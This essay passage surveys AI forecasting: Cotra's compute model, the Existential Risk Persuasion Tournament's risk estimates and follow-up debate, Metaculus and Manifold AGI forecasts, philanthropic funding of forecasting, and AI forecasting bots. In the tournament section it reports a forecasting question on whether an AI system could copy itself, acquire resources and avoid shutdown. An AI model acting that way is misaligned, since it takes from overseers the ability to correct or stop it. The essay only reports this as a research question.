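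Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that three of four measures of capability had already sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A forecaster relying on loss would therefore have seen little progress between 2023 and 2025, while one relying on a capability index would have seen a great deal.

Cotra's newer forecasts have also been too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reports that AI was progressing faster than she had expected on METR's task time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Her compute model and this forecast both erred toward slow progress, which is a reason to adjust for that bias, although a correction based on two errors could easily go too far.

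### Why funders and researchers listened

Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, said Cotra's model influenced his own timelines more than anything except his trust in other people's judgment. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for general readers on Cold Takes, describes the model as the forecast he found most informative, despite its many uncertain assumptions. The model thus had a reader who could act on it, which Naik's case for scenarios at MIRI had lacked.

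It also gave critics specific assumptions to dispute. Cotra published the calculations as a Python program and a spreadsheet, along with aggressive and conservative versions. She worked with the research organization Ought so that readers could see other people's forecasts for individual inputs. Someone who thought algorithms were improving faster could change one number and get a new date within minutes. A reader who disagreed with a scenario would have to rewrite the story, and might not be able to tell afterward which assumption had changed the outcome.

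Most importantly, outsiders could check some of the inputs within a few years, without waiting for AGI. Crox found that Cotra had been roughly right about spending and badly wrong about algorithms. Such checks partly solve the feedback problem that Armstrong and Sotala described, although the training requirement itself remains untested.

A scenario planner would find this part of the model useful. Data centers take years to plan and build, so the ones under construction give a forecaster some indication of how much computing power will be available a few years later. Wack would have called this a predetermined element, like the rain on the upper Ganges.

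The planner would object that the model leaves out politics. A war over Taiwan could destroy the factories that make most advanced chips, and an international agreement could forbid large training runs. A user can represent either event by lowering the growth in computation, but nothing in the model would lead the user to expect the event or see what else it would change. After a war, for example, China and the United States might stop sharing safety research, and their armies might take control of the leading AI companies. An estimate of when enough computation will become affordable is of little help in preparing for such changes.

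Institutions matter too. If gw is right, the clearest bend in the loss data came from OpenAI's trouble with training and its recovery. A model of industry-wide trends would treat that as noise, but a regulator might want to know that a leading company can stagnate for two years and then jump ahead in months. Surprises can also come from factors the model doesn't track. Astral Codex Ten notes that reasoning models improved AI around 2024 through a quantity Cotra had not been measuring, though it says this probably doesn't explain much of her error.

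Defenders of the model can reply that nobody could put all of this into a calculation, and that a scenario team in 2020 might not have foreseen reasoning models either. But forecasters can also use a model to answer more useful questions than when AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help decision-makers judge whether their own actions would change that chance. They suggest asking how timelines would shift under different investments or diplomatic agreements. They also want independent teams to challenge the core assumptions of compute-based models, as happens with climate models.

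A foundation could have used Cotra's report this way in 2020 by treating its six anchors as separate scenarios. At the rates in the toy example, a developer could afford the lifetime anchor's median requirement by about 2031 and the evolution anchor's by about 2060. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, so it barely affected her median. A scenario team could still have kept the 2031 scenario and asked which grants the foundation would then regret not having made.

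## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the dispute over risk probabilities

A government could know when transformative AI will arrive without knowing how dangerous it will be. In 2022 Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts on particular threats to estimate the danger. They also wanted to find out whether the two groups could persuade each other.

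### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers asked 169 people 172 questions about subjects including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, debated them in teams, wrote explanations and revised their forecasts.

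Like a prediction market, a tournament can't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. For the long-range questions, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In theory, if forecasters all work hard and have no better way to predict one another's answers, each does best by trying to estimate the true probability. The organizers also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

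In the table below, the medians for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the medians for AI come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The experts in the AI medians are AI specialists. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
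|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every risk. Perhaps they were the most careful forecasters, but people who hold the majority view may also find it easier to guess what the majority thinks.

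The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup and 51% dropped out, compared with 9% and 19% of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions may also have affected their estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, but the organizers had not tested that.

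### Why so few people changed their minds

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Some participants blamed the format. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies and having forgotten the subject by the time they came. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated questions. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them while working on a dozen other questions.

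The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, who were likely to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks the two groups read, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

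The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

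The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. One was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview for 80,000 Hours, the institute's research director says the skeptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if this happened, but gave it only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if it didn't happen (1% × 1% + 99% × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%), so they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer.

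This was still one of the best cruxes. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The two groups agreed much more about some events further in the future, as the medians below show.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
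| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Timing seems to explain much of the disagreement. However, the thousand-year question changed the outcome as well as the deadline. The outcome was severe harm, which included the loss of half the population and a large fall in human well-being, so the longer period alone can't explain the agreement on that question.

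The groups also reasoned differently. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that the skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Yudkowsky had given readers much the same advice in *Burdensome Details*. But the concerned group made a similar argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Which side needs more assumptions depends on which outcome one treats as normal.

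A superforecaster who commented on the results thought that a complicated argument deserves less trust if it fails to convince careful outsiders. A participant replied that the organizers had picked these outsiders because they already disagreed. That is a good reason not to infer much from the second study alone. But the organizers had not selected superforecasters for skepticism in the original tournament, and few of those superforecasters changed their minds either, which is some evidence against the argument for a high risk. The superforecasters' own arguments were not much more persuasive to the other side.

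### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of the four main AI questions. The first three were about scores on standard tests of AI systems.

| Subject | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
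| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts came closer each time, although they also underestimated the pace of progress. Their median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. The experts gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results count in the experts' favor, but not as four independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have missed all of them.

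Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the experts by more. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they generally expected faster technological change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in the two groups could not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably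 more accurate than a typical individual's.

The organizers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. But accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar estimates of the risks by 2100, and the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

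### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say governments should ignore the tournament's estimates of extinction risk, even though they consider it the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. They do not object to using such forecasts in research or private decisions, but they argue that governments owe people a justification before restricting their freedom. A government that banned companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, would have to explain to them why the risk justified their sacrifice, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% would not be an adequate explanation.

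They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. Choosing the cases always takes some judgment, but they find no suitable ones for AI extinction. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

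A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls with size, and they can use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global disaster. Forecasters who compare AI with the computing power of the brain attempt something similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor find their assumptions much weaker. Their calculations also leave out whether people could control the AI.

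The remaining option is to rely on a forecaster's judgment. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to be visible on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

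Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whose judgment to trust, because exaggerating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score on the usual measures. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead on the Brier score.

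The trillion comes mainly from the example's setup. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects them differently, and only 1% of the questions concern rare events. An organizer who wanted to catch the exaggeration would ask only about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about three should happen, and the chance of none happening would be under 5%. A few hundred questions could therefore expose the exaggeration. They still wouldn't show whether someone who is good at judging rare floods and bank failures is also good at judging AI, so the problem of finding similar cases remains.

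Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a higher estimate seems safer. But under any rule that rewards honest estimates, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should say about 0.5%, which is also the right figure to use in making decisions.

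They add that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters. If they had to trust one group, they would choose the superforecasters, because past research found that subject experts forecast worse. The tournament's later results don't support that choice for AI.

### The forecasters' reply

Like Tetlock in his reply to Taleb, Karger argues that policymakers can't avoid probabilities. When members of Congress hold a hearing on the dangers of AI, they already assume the risk is large enough to deserve their time, but they rarely say how large they think it is. Once experts and superforecasters have published their estimates, a participant in the debate can say that both are too high or too low and explain why. Karger compares these estimates to surveys of economists' inflation expectations, which have run since the 1960s. The comparison is somewhat too favorable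 to his project, because inflation forecasts can be checked much sooner than forecasts of existential risk.

He is right that a choice implies something about the odds. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worth buying whenever the risk is above 0.01%. The median AI expert put the risk at 12% and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%, so both would buy it. If the measure costs $1 trillion, the risk has to be above 10%, so only the expert would buy it. A government that turns it down at that price is acting as if the risk were below 10%, even if it refuses to name a figure.

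Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the expensive measure in this example, because that decision depends entirely on whether the risk is 2% or 12%, and neither group has been able to justify its estimate to the other after months of trying. The decision about the cheap measure is the same at either probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice is harder to defend. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, but they also reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader asked why governments shouldn't also require policies to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the weakness of the forecasts, and someone who gave more weight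 to the lives at stake could reasonably put the burden on those who oppose restrictions.

Publishing a number doesn't always make a disagreement clear. Lina Khan, then head of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Karger concedes that nobody yet knows how to get reliable estimates of very small probabilities from people. He also acknowledges that a policymaker will find it easier to act on an analyst's reasons than on an unexplained figure from a crowd.

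Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI risk has no baseline that excludes efforts to reduce it, a problem that better forecasters wouldn't solve. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A 3% risk might therefore mean that AI is fairly safe, or that it is very dangerous and people will probably work hard enough to contain it. Only the second reading is a reason to spend more on safety. Asking forecasters for the risk with and without a particular law would help, but they would still have no similar cases to count.

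### The complaint that the numbers are too low

Many people in AI safety have the opposite objection. They think the danger is obviously far above 0.38%, so a method that produces that figure must not work on this subject. The superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions that closed within months, and some members of the concerned group had forecasting records just as good. One participant who read LessWrong wrote that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could still dismiss recent AI progress as hype, and that he had not prepared to argue with them.

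Rejecting a method only because one dislikes its answer is circular. Critics have a better argument in the near-term results, where superforecasters clearly underestimated AI progress. Someone who expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 probably also expected dangerous systems too late, and should now raise their estimate of the risk by 2100. It is hard to say by how much, because the skeptics in the follow-up study already gave a 90% chance that very capable AI would arrive by 2100. Faster progress mainly changes when they would expect it, and they had other reasons to think humanity would survive.

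Some participants also considered the risk serious even though they gave it a low probability. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Superforecasters and experts differed eightfold on the probability of extinction, but when the tournament's organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the various threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Do scenarios avoid the problem?

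A scenario team can write a story in which AI destroys humanity without saying how likely it is. But the defense-style planning that Sarma and colleagues recommend starts from futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and calling a future plausible involves a judgment about its probability. Planners leave out an alien invasion, which would also be consequential and demanding, because they consider it too unlikely. They would have to decide whether a 0.38% chance is high enough to include a scenario in which AI destroys humanity.

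Once the extinction story is in the set, scenarios work well for judging measures that impose little burden. A law that makes AI companies report serious accidents would be useful whether AI turns out to be deadly or merely unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies of this kind, which a scenario planner would call robust. But a ten-year halt to AI development might save everyone in one story and delay medical advances for nothing in the others. If the team rejects the halt because it does badly in most stories, it has treated extinction as just one case among several, and if it recommends the halt because extinction is the worst outcome, it has let that story outweigh all the others. Either way, the team has weighed the risks without stating its weights, which an outsider will find harder to challenge than a published probability of 3%.

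Scenarios could still have helped the tournament's organizers. The dates 2045 and 2450 suggest that the two camps imagine very different centuries, and a percentage for 2100 leaves out most of that difference. After the follow-up study, the institute listed an open question about how much participants' forecasts depended on their stories of how AI goes well or badly. A scenario team would have started with that question and could then have tested each proposed law against both camps' stories.

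Scenario planning would have had trouble with signposts, however, which are events that show which scenario is unfolding. The follow-up study's cruxes serve the same purpose, and the researchers and participants proposed about 250 of them. Resolving even one of the best would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place. If a government wrote one scenario for each camp and waited for events to show which was right, its advisers might still be divided in 2030.

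## Metaculus and the philanthropic funding of forecasting

Participants in the risk tournament worked on their forecasts for months and could win prize money. But most of the AI forecasts people quote come from public websites where anyone can enter a prediction for free. The best known of these sites are Metaculus and Manifold.

### How the two sites combine forecasts

Metaculus users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a probability distribution for a date or quantity, and can change it later. There is no trading. The site combines these forecasts into a "community prediction". For a yes-or-no question, this is the median, with more weight on recent forecasts. If three people say 10%, 20% and 90% on the same day, the prediction is 20%, so one extreme forecast has little effect. For a date, the site averages the distributions. Users earn points for accuracy, partly relative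 to everyone else who answered. The community prediction has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters in every two-year period since 2016.

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. According to workshop notes posted on a Manifold site, Scott Alexander's writing on prediction markets helped prompt Manifold's founding. Confident traders on Manifold can move a price further by staking more, while Metaculus gives confident users no extra weight.

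Manifold's questions can be very loosely defined. One market, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, defined AGI only in general terms, as AI that learns and solves problems as flexibly as a person does. At one point its price was 5%, after users had traded about 230,000 units of play money. Two traders could agree on everything AI could do in 2025 and still disagree about how the market should resolve.

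### The AGI date

Metaculus' best-known AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020 and has stricter criteria. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, a single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person. The same system must also have general robotic abilities and score highly on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

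In 2020 the median answer was about 2070. The table shows how it has moved more recently.

| Date of forecast | Median date of AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July and October 2026 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The median moved nearly 40 years closer in the first four years or so. Between February 2025 and February 2026 it moved three years further away, even though AI was improving faster than most forecasters had expected for much of that time. Perhaps users thought that robots were falling behind language models, which would delay the date because one system has to meet all four criteria.

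Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus' community prediction has been well calibrated on questions that have closed. They also warn that platforms tend to define AGI more narrowly than expert surveys do, which probably makes the platforms' forecast dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that people with a stake in AI companies may have a reason to manipulate a market's price, which is easiest when few people are trading.

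A second Metaculus question is about when "weak" AGI will arrive. The Decoder reports that a single system must, among other things, solve the SAT's math section from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the early 2020s, the median forecast fell from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. January 2026 has passed, and the median is now September 2027. The crowd may have been too optimistic about AI, or about how soon a developer would choose to test a chatbot on an old video game.

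Metaculus forecasts don't always fit together. Users expect weak AGI in September 2027 and superintelligent AI about 28 months after that. This puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Medians of skewed distributions don't add up exactly, and different people answered each question, but a planner who relied on all three forecasts would prepare for superintelligence to arrive before general AI.

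Metaculus users have also given much more attention to when AGI will arrive than to what it will change. About 1,900 people have forecast the date, but only 28 have forecast the share of Americans who will have jobs five years later (the median is 39.7%). The labor ministry in the earlier example would care more about the employment question.

### The foundation's grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began making forecasting grants in 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* lists Tetlock's research, the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and the software developer Sage among the recipients. Luke Muehlhauser's AI governance team handled the grants at first. In January 2024 the foundation gave forecasting its own program with two full-time staff. One of them, Tereick, wrote in *New Grantmaking Program* (2024) that the team was not yet certain which kinds of project were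 most promising. By November 2025 the foundation had made 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million.

The program's last open call offered $8 million to $10 million for AI tools. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* asked mainly for systems that produce probabilities, and contrasted these with "qualitative forecasting methods like scenario analysis". But the foundation saw potential in combining the two approaches, and its examples of projects it might fund included a tool that helps users write scenarios and perhaps plays them out as a war game.

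Applications closed on February 6, 2026. On February 25 the foundation announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund has been inactive since March 30. Coefficient Giving still uses forecasts itself and says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the one for transformative AI. Neither notice explains the decision. The foundation may have become less convinced that forecasting deserved its own program, or it may have decided that AI specialists should choose the AI forecasts.

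### Why numbers suit grantmakers, forum writers and job seekers

Coefficient Giving's staff often predict the results of a grant before they approve it. Someone who gives each of 50 grants a 70% chance of success and sees 25 succeed learns within a few years to be less confident. The foundation argues that numbers also prevent misunderstandings, because one colleague's "probably" may mean 60% and another's 90%.

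Numbers also let a grantmaker rank projects that have little in common. Suppose one project has a 40% chance of getting a state to require AI companies to report accidents, and another has a 5% chance of securing a national law that would do ten times as much good. If the state law is worth 1 unit, the expected values are 0.4 and 0.5, so the national campaign ranks higher. The ranking is fragile, since it reverses if the 5% should have been 3%. But a set of scenarios would leave the grantmaker with a different ranking for each scenario and no single ranking to use in dividing the budget.

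AI forecasters have often failed to take advantage of this. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) argues that they have rarely tied their questions to specific decisions. One of the first questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress was how many papers on language processing would appear online. Few grants, if any, probably depend on the answer. Coefficient Giving told applicants that even a forecast about an important event may not guide anyone's actions. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to act differently. Coefficient Giving preferred conditional forecasts, such as how much emissions would fall under a particular carbon tax.

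Forum writers have another reason to like numbers. An unknown writer with a good public forecasting record can gain a reputation without a degree or a prestigious employer. Marcus Abramovitch was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster for about a year and was still eighth two years after he stopped. A writer can also gain respect by admitting errors, as Todd did when he scored his own March 2025 article on AGI alongside other people's forecasts. He judged that only the heads of AI companies had been mostly too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Scenario planners have no public ranking, so they have much less to show a skeptical stranger.

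A forecast date is easy to use when choosing a career, but it can shift by years within months. A student who started a five-year doctorate in the fall of 2026 might want to finish before AGI arrives. She probably won't if the November 2030 median is right, though she probably would under the April 2033 median from eight months earlier. Since the forecast is likely to move by years during her studies, she should choose a degree that would be worth having either way, as a scenario planner would have advised her at the start.

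### Why consultants and military planners prefer scenarios

Herman Kahn's corporate clients in the 1960s paid for help thinking about the future, and his institute could keep them if their executives found the sessions useful. Scenario consultants still work much the same way. If they added probabilities, they would create a record of their forecasts that competitors could use against them. Probabilities could also embarrass the client, since a chief executive who has bet the company on fast growth may not want a document on file that gives it a 20% chance.

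Military planners have to be ready for dangerous events that probably won't happen. If an officer puts the chance of an invasion at 10% and the invasion happens, the forecast was still reasonable, but the officer will be in serious trouble if there is no plan. The officer's superiors reward preparation, so a better Brier score is worth little to the officer. According to an article in *Intelligence and National Security*, the most fundamental obstacle to using forecasts was that decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities.

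American intelligence agencies paid for Tetlock's tournament and for two successors to Hanson's market, so it would be unfair to conclude that governments simply fear being scored. Forecasters have mixed incentives too. A tournament organizer needs many questions to tell skill from luck, so participants face 30 to 50 of them and can't spend ten hours on each. A trader in a prediction market can lose money by explaining a good idea before others have acted on it. An organization that depends on a foundation whose staff already like probabilities has little reason to ask whether another method would serve them better.

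### Forecasting as a culture

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang studied how these habits hold the AI safety community together. Their 2024 paper described it as an epistemic community with forecasting as one of its four main sites. Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, hosted an early presentation of the work.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes its method as ethnography, which here meant observing how people behave on web forums, on forecasting platforms and in prize competitions. It sets out to explain how the AI safety community sustains itself through social, intellectual and organizational practices, and concludes that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a campus group, read the forums, start to think about AI in terms of timelines, and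 later take those ideas to a company or a government office.

In the 2026 paper, Ahmed and colleagues found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close networks and shared jargon give a fairly small group a lot of influence over policy. They also saw a risk of monoculture, in which everyone reasons the same way and makes the same mistakes.

An ethnography can show that people value forecasting and teach it to newcomers, but not whether their forecasts are good. Ahmed and colleagues also decided not to study parallel communities in depth, such as researchers working on AI's present harms, so their work doesn't show whether AI safety is unusually insular. Scenario planners also have their own jargon, close networks and founding stories. Still, a community that trains its members to admire calibration will tend to fund more forecasting, whether or not it leads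 to better decisions.

### Abramovitch's case against funding

Abramovitch made a blunter version of this argument on a forum for effective altruists in 2026. He wrote that forecasting had become part of effective altruist and rationalist culture, much like living in group houses, and that donors should stop paying for it. He cited his Manifold ranking and the tens of thousands of dollars he had won on Polymarket, a real-money site, to show that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

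He estimated that effective altruists had spent close to $100 million on forecasting. This is more than twice the foundation's figure, but it also covers other donors and investments in companies such as Manifold, and he didn't itemize it. For comparison, he pointed to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. He could find no case in which a forecast had demonstrably improved a decision about a goal that effective altruists care about. He accepted that donors should sometimes fund long shots, but thought they should drop the ones that don't produce results.

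Abramovitch also argued that if forecasts were really useful, donors would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but they had instead paid for more platforms and tools. He suspected that people kept forecasting because it is an enjoyable game that feels like work, even when it consists of moving a market from 57% to 53%.

His comparison with charities is too strict. A think tank or a statistics office can't count lives saved either. His standard would also rule out funding scenario planning, since nobody has shown convincingly that it helped even Shell. But he is right that more spending requires stronger evidence. Ten years of grants should have produced a few decisions that outsiders can examine.

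### Rosenberg's reply

Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute and co-founded it with Tetlock and others, disclosed this conflict of interest at the start of a long reply. Abramovitch said the institute had received tens of millions of dollars in grants, and told Rosenberg that it is hard to convince people of something when their job depends on not believing it.

Rosenberg said the institute had influenced AI companies' policies for handling increasingly capable models and had advised senior American national security officials, but he could not give details because the work was confidential. He also listed citations in the International AI Safety Report and in major newspapers. He argued that somebody should carefully test forecasts of AI's arrival because they already affect many people's careers.

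Rosenberg's most specific public example involved the existential risk tournament. Its participants had predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and the results of those tests did little to explain why people disagreed about the danger. He said this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to request proposals for better tests. Outsiders can check that claim, because the foundation cited the tournament in its request. The forecast did affect a decision, but the decision-maker was the institute's own funder, which already believed that forecasts matter.

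Rosenberg conceded that the accuracy of experts and superforecasters on AI progress had underwhelmed him, and that forecasting research had had far less effect than he had long hoped. He also acknowledged that researchers still had trouble matching conditional forecasts to the choices officials face. He was uncertain whether the field would achieve enough, and wanted donors to compare it with think tanks and public data projects.

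Other commenters objected to his evidence. One pointed out that being cited, or even influencing policy, doesn't show that the policy improved. Another thought the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction was so obviously wrong that the institute's advice might have made AI companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that superforecasters and specialists had largely agreed about AI's role in biological attacks and cyberattacks, the subjects of that advice.

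Another objection was that Rosenberg's defense of forecasting rested almost entirely on AI, so donors should compare forecasting with other ways of making AI safer. Rosenberg more or less agreed, and said that most of the institute's funding had gone to work on AI or on automating forecasts. Coefficient Giving had already moved in this direction by closing its separate forecasting fund and continuing to make some forecasting grants from its AI fund.

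A randomized trial could help settle the dispute. One commenter, who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, did not know of any such trial but was preparing one.

### Numbers without reasons

Even people who like forecasting complain that platforms publish probabilities without the reasoning behind them. A co-founder of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, made this complaint in 2024 after working at Metaculus. When he invited top forecasters to explain their thinking to an audience, he found their models simple and clever, but readers of the site saw only the combined number above a mix of comments. When he showed senior people forecasts he had chosen for their relevance, they often glanced at the accuracy record and asked how they were supposed to use it.

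He thought the lack of reasons did the most harm on AI questions, where forecasts were also less accurate. Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.182 on AI questions, compared with 0.11 overall (lower is better). AI questions may just be harder, but readers still need the reasons more when they can't rely on the forecast.

Reasons also help forecasters combine their estimates correctly, because percentages alone don't show whether the estimates rest on separate evidence. Suppose several advisers each tell a president that there is a 70% chance a terrorist leader is in a certain house. The combined chance should be well above 70% if each adviser has separate evidence, but about 70% if they have all read the same report.

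Some forecasts are still useful without an explanation. People plan around weather forecasts without seeing the model, and readers can at least infer from a sudden change in the median AGI forecast that something has happened. Rosenberg agreed that forecasts work best alongside detailed research reports. An organization that added such reports to its forecasts would do much of what a scenario team does, but would also commit to a probability.

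### AI forecasters

AI may soon make the old spending pattern obsolete. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems compete with ten of its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If all the questions were of this type, a score of −0.26 would mean that the bots typically gave the outcome about 0.3% less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, or about 18% less. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had nearly closed by the spring of 2026. Individual professionals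 still took the top four places in the summer.

The prompt for Metaculus' own bots draws on both scenario planning and quantitative forecasting. It instructs the model to describe one scenario that leads to "yes" and one that leads to "no", and to keep in mind that the world usually changes slowly, before giving a probability.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Epoch AI explains that it uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Half of a system's score comes from questions on prediction markets and half from questions that a program generates from databases of, for example, economic statistics. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

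The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, however, and had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were being compared with superforecasters' performance from two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

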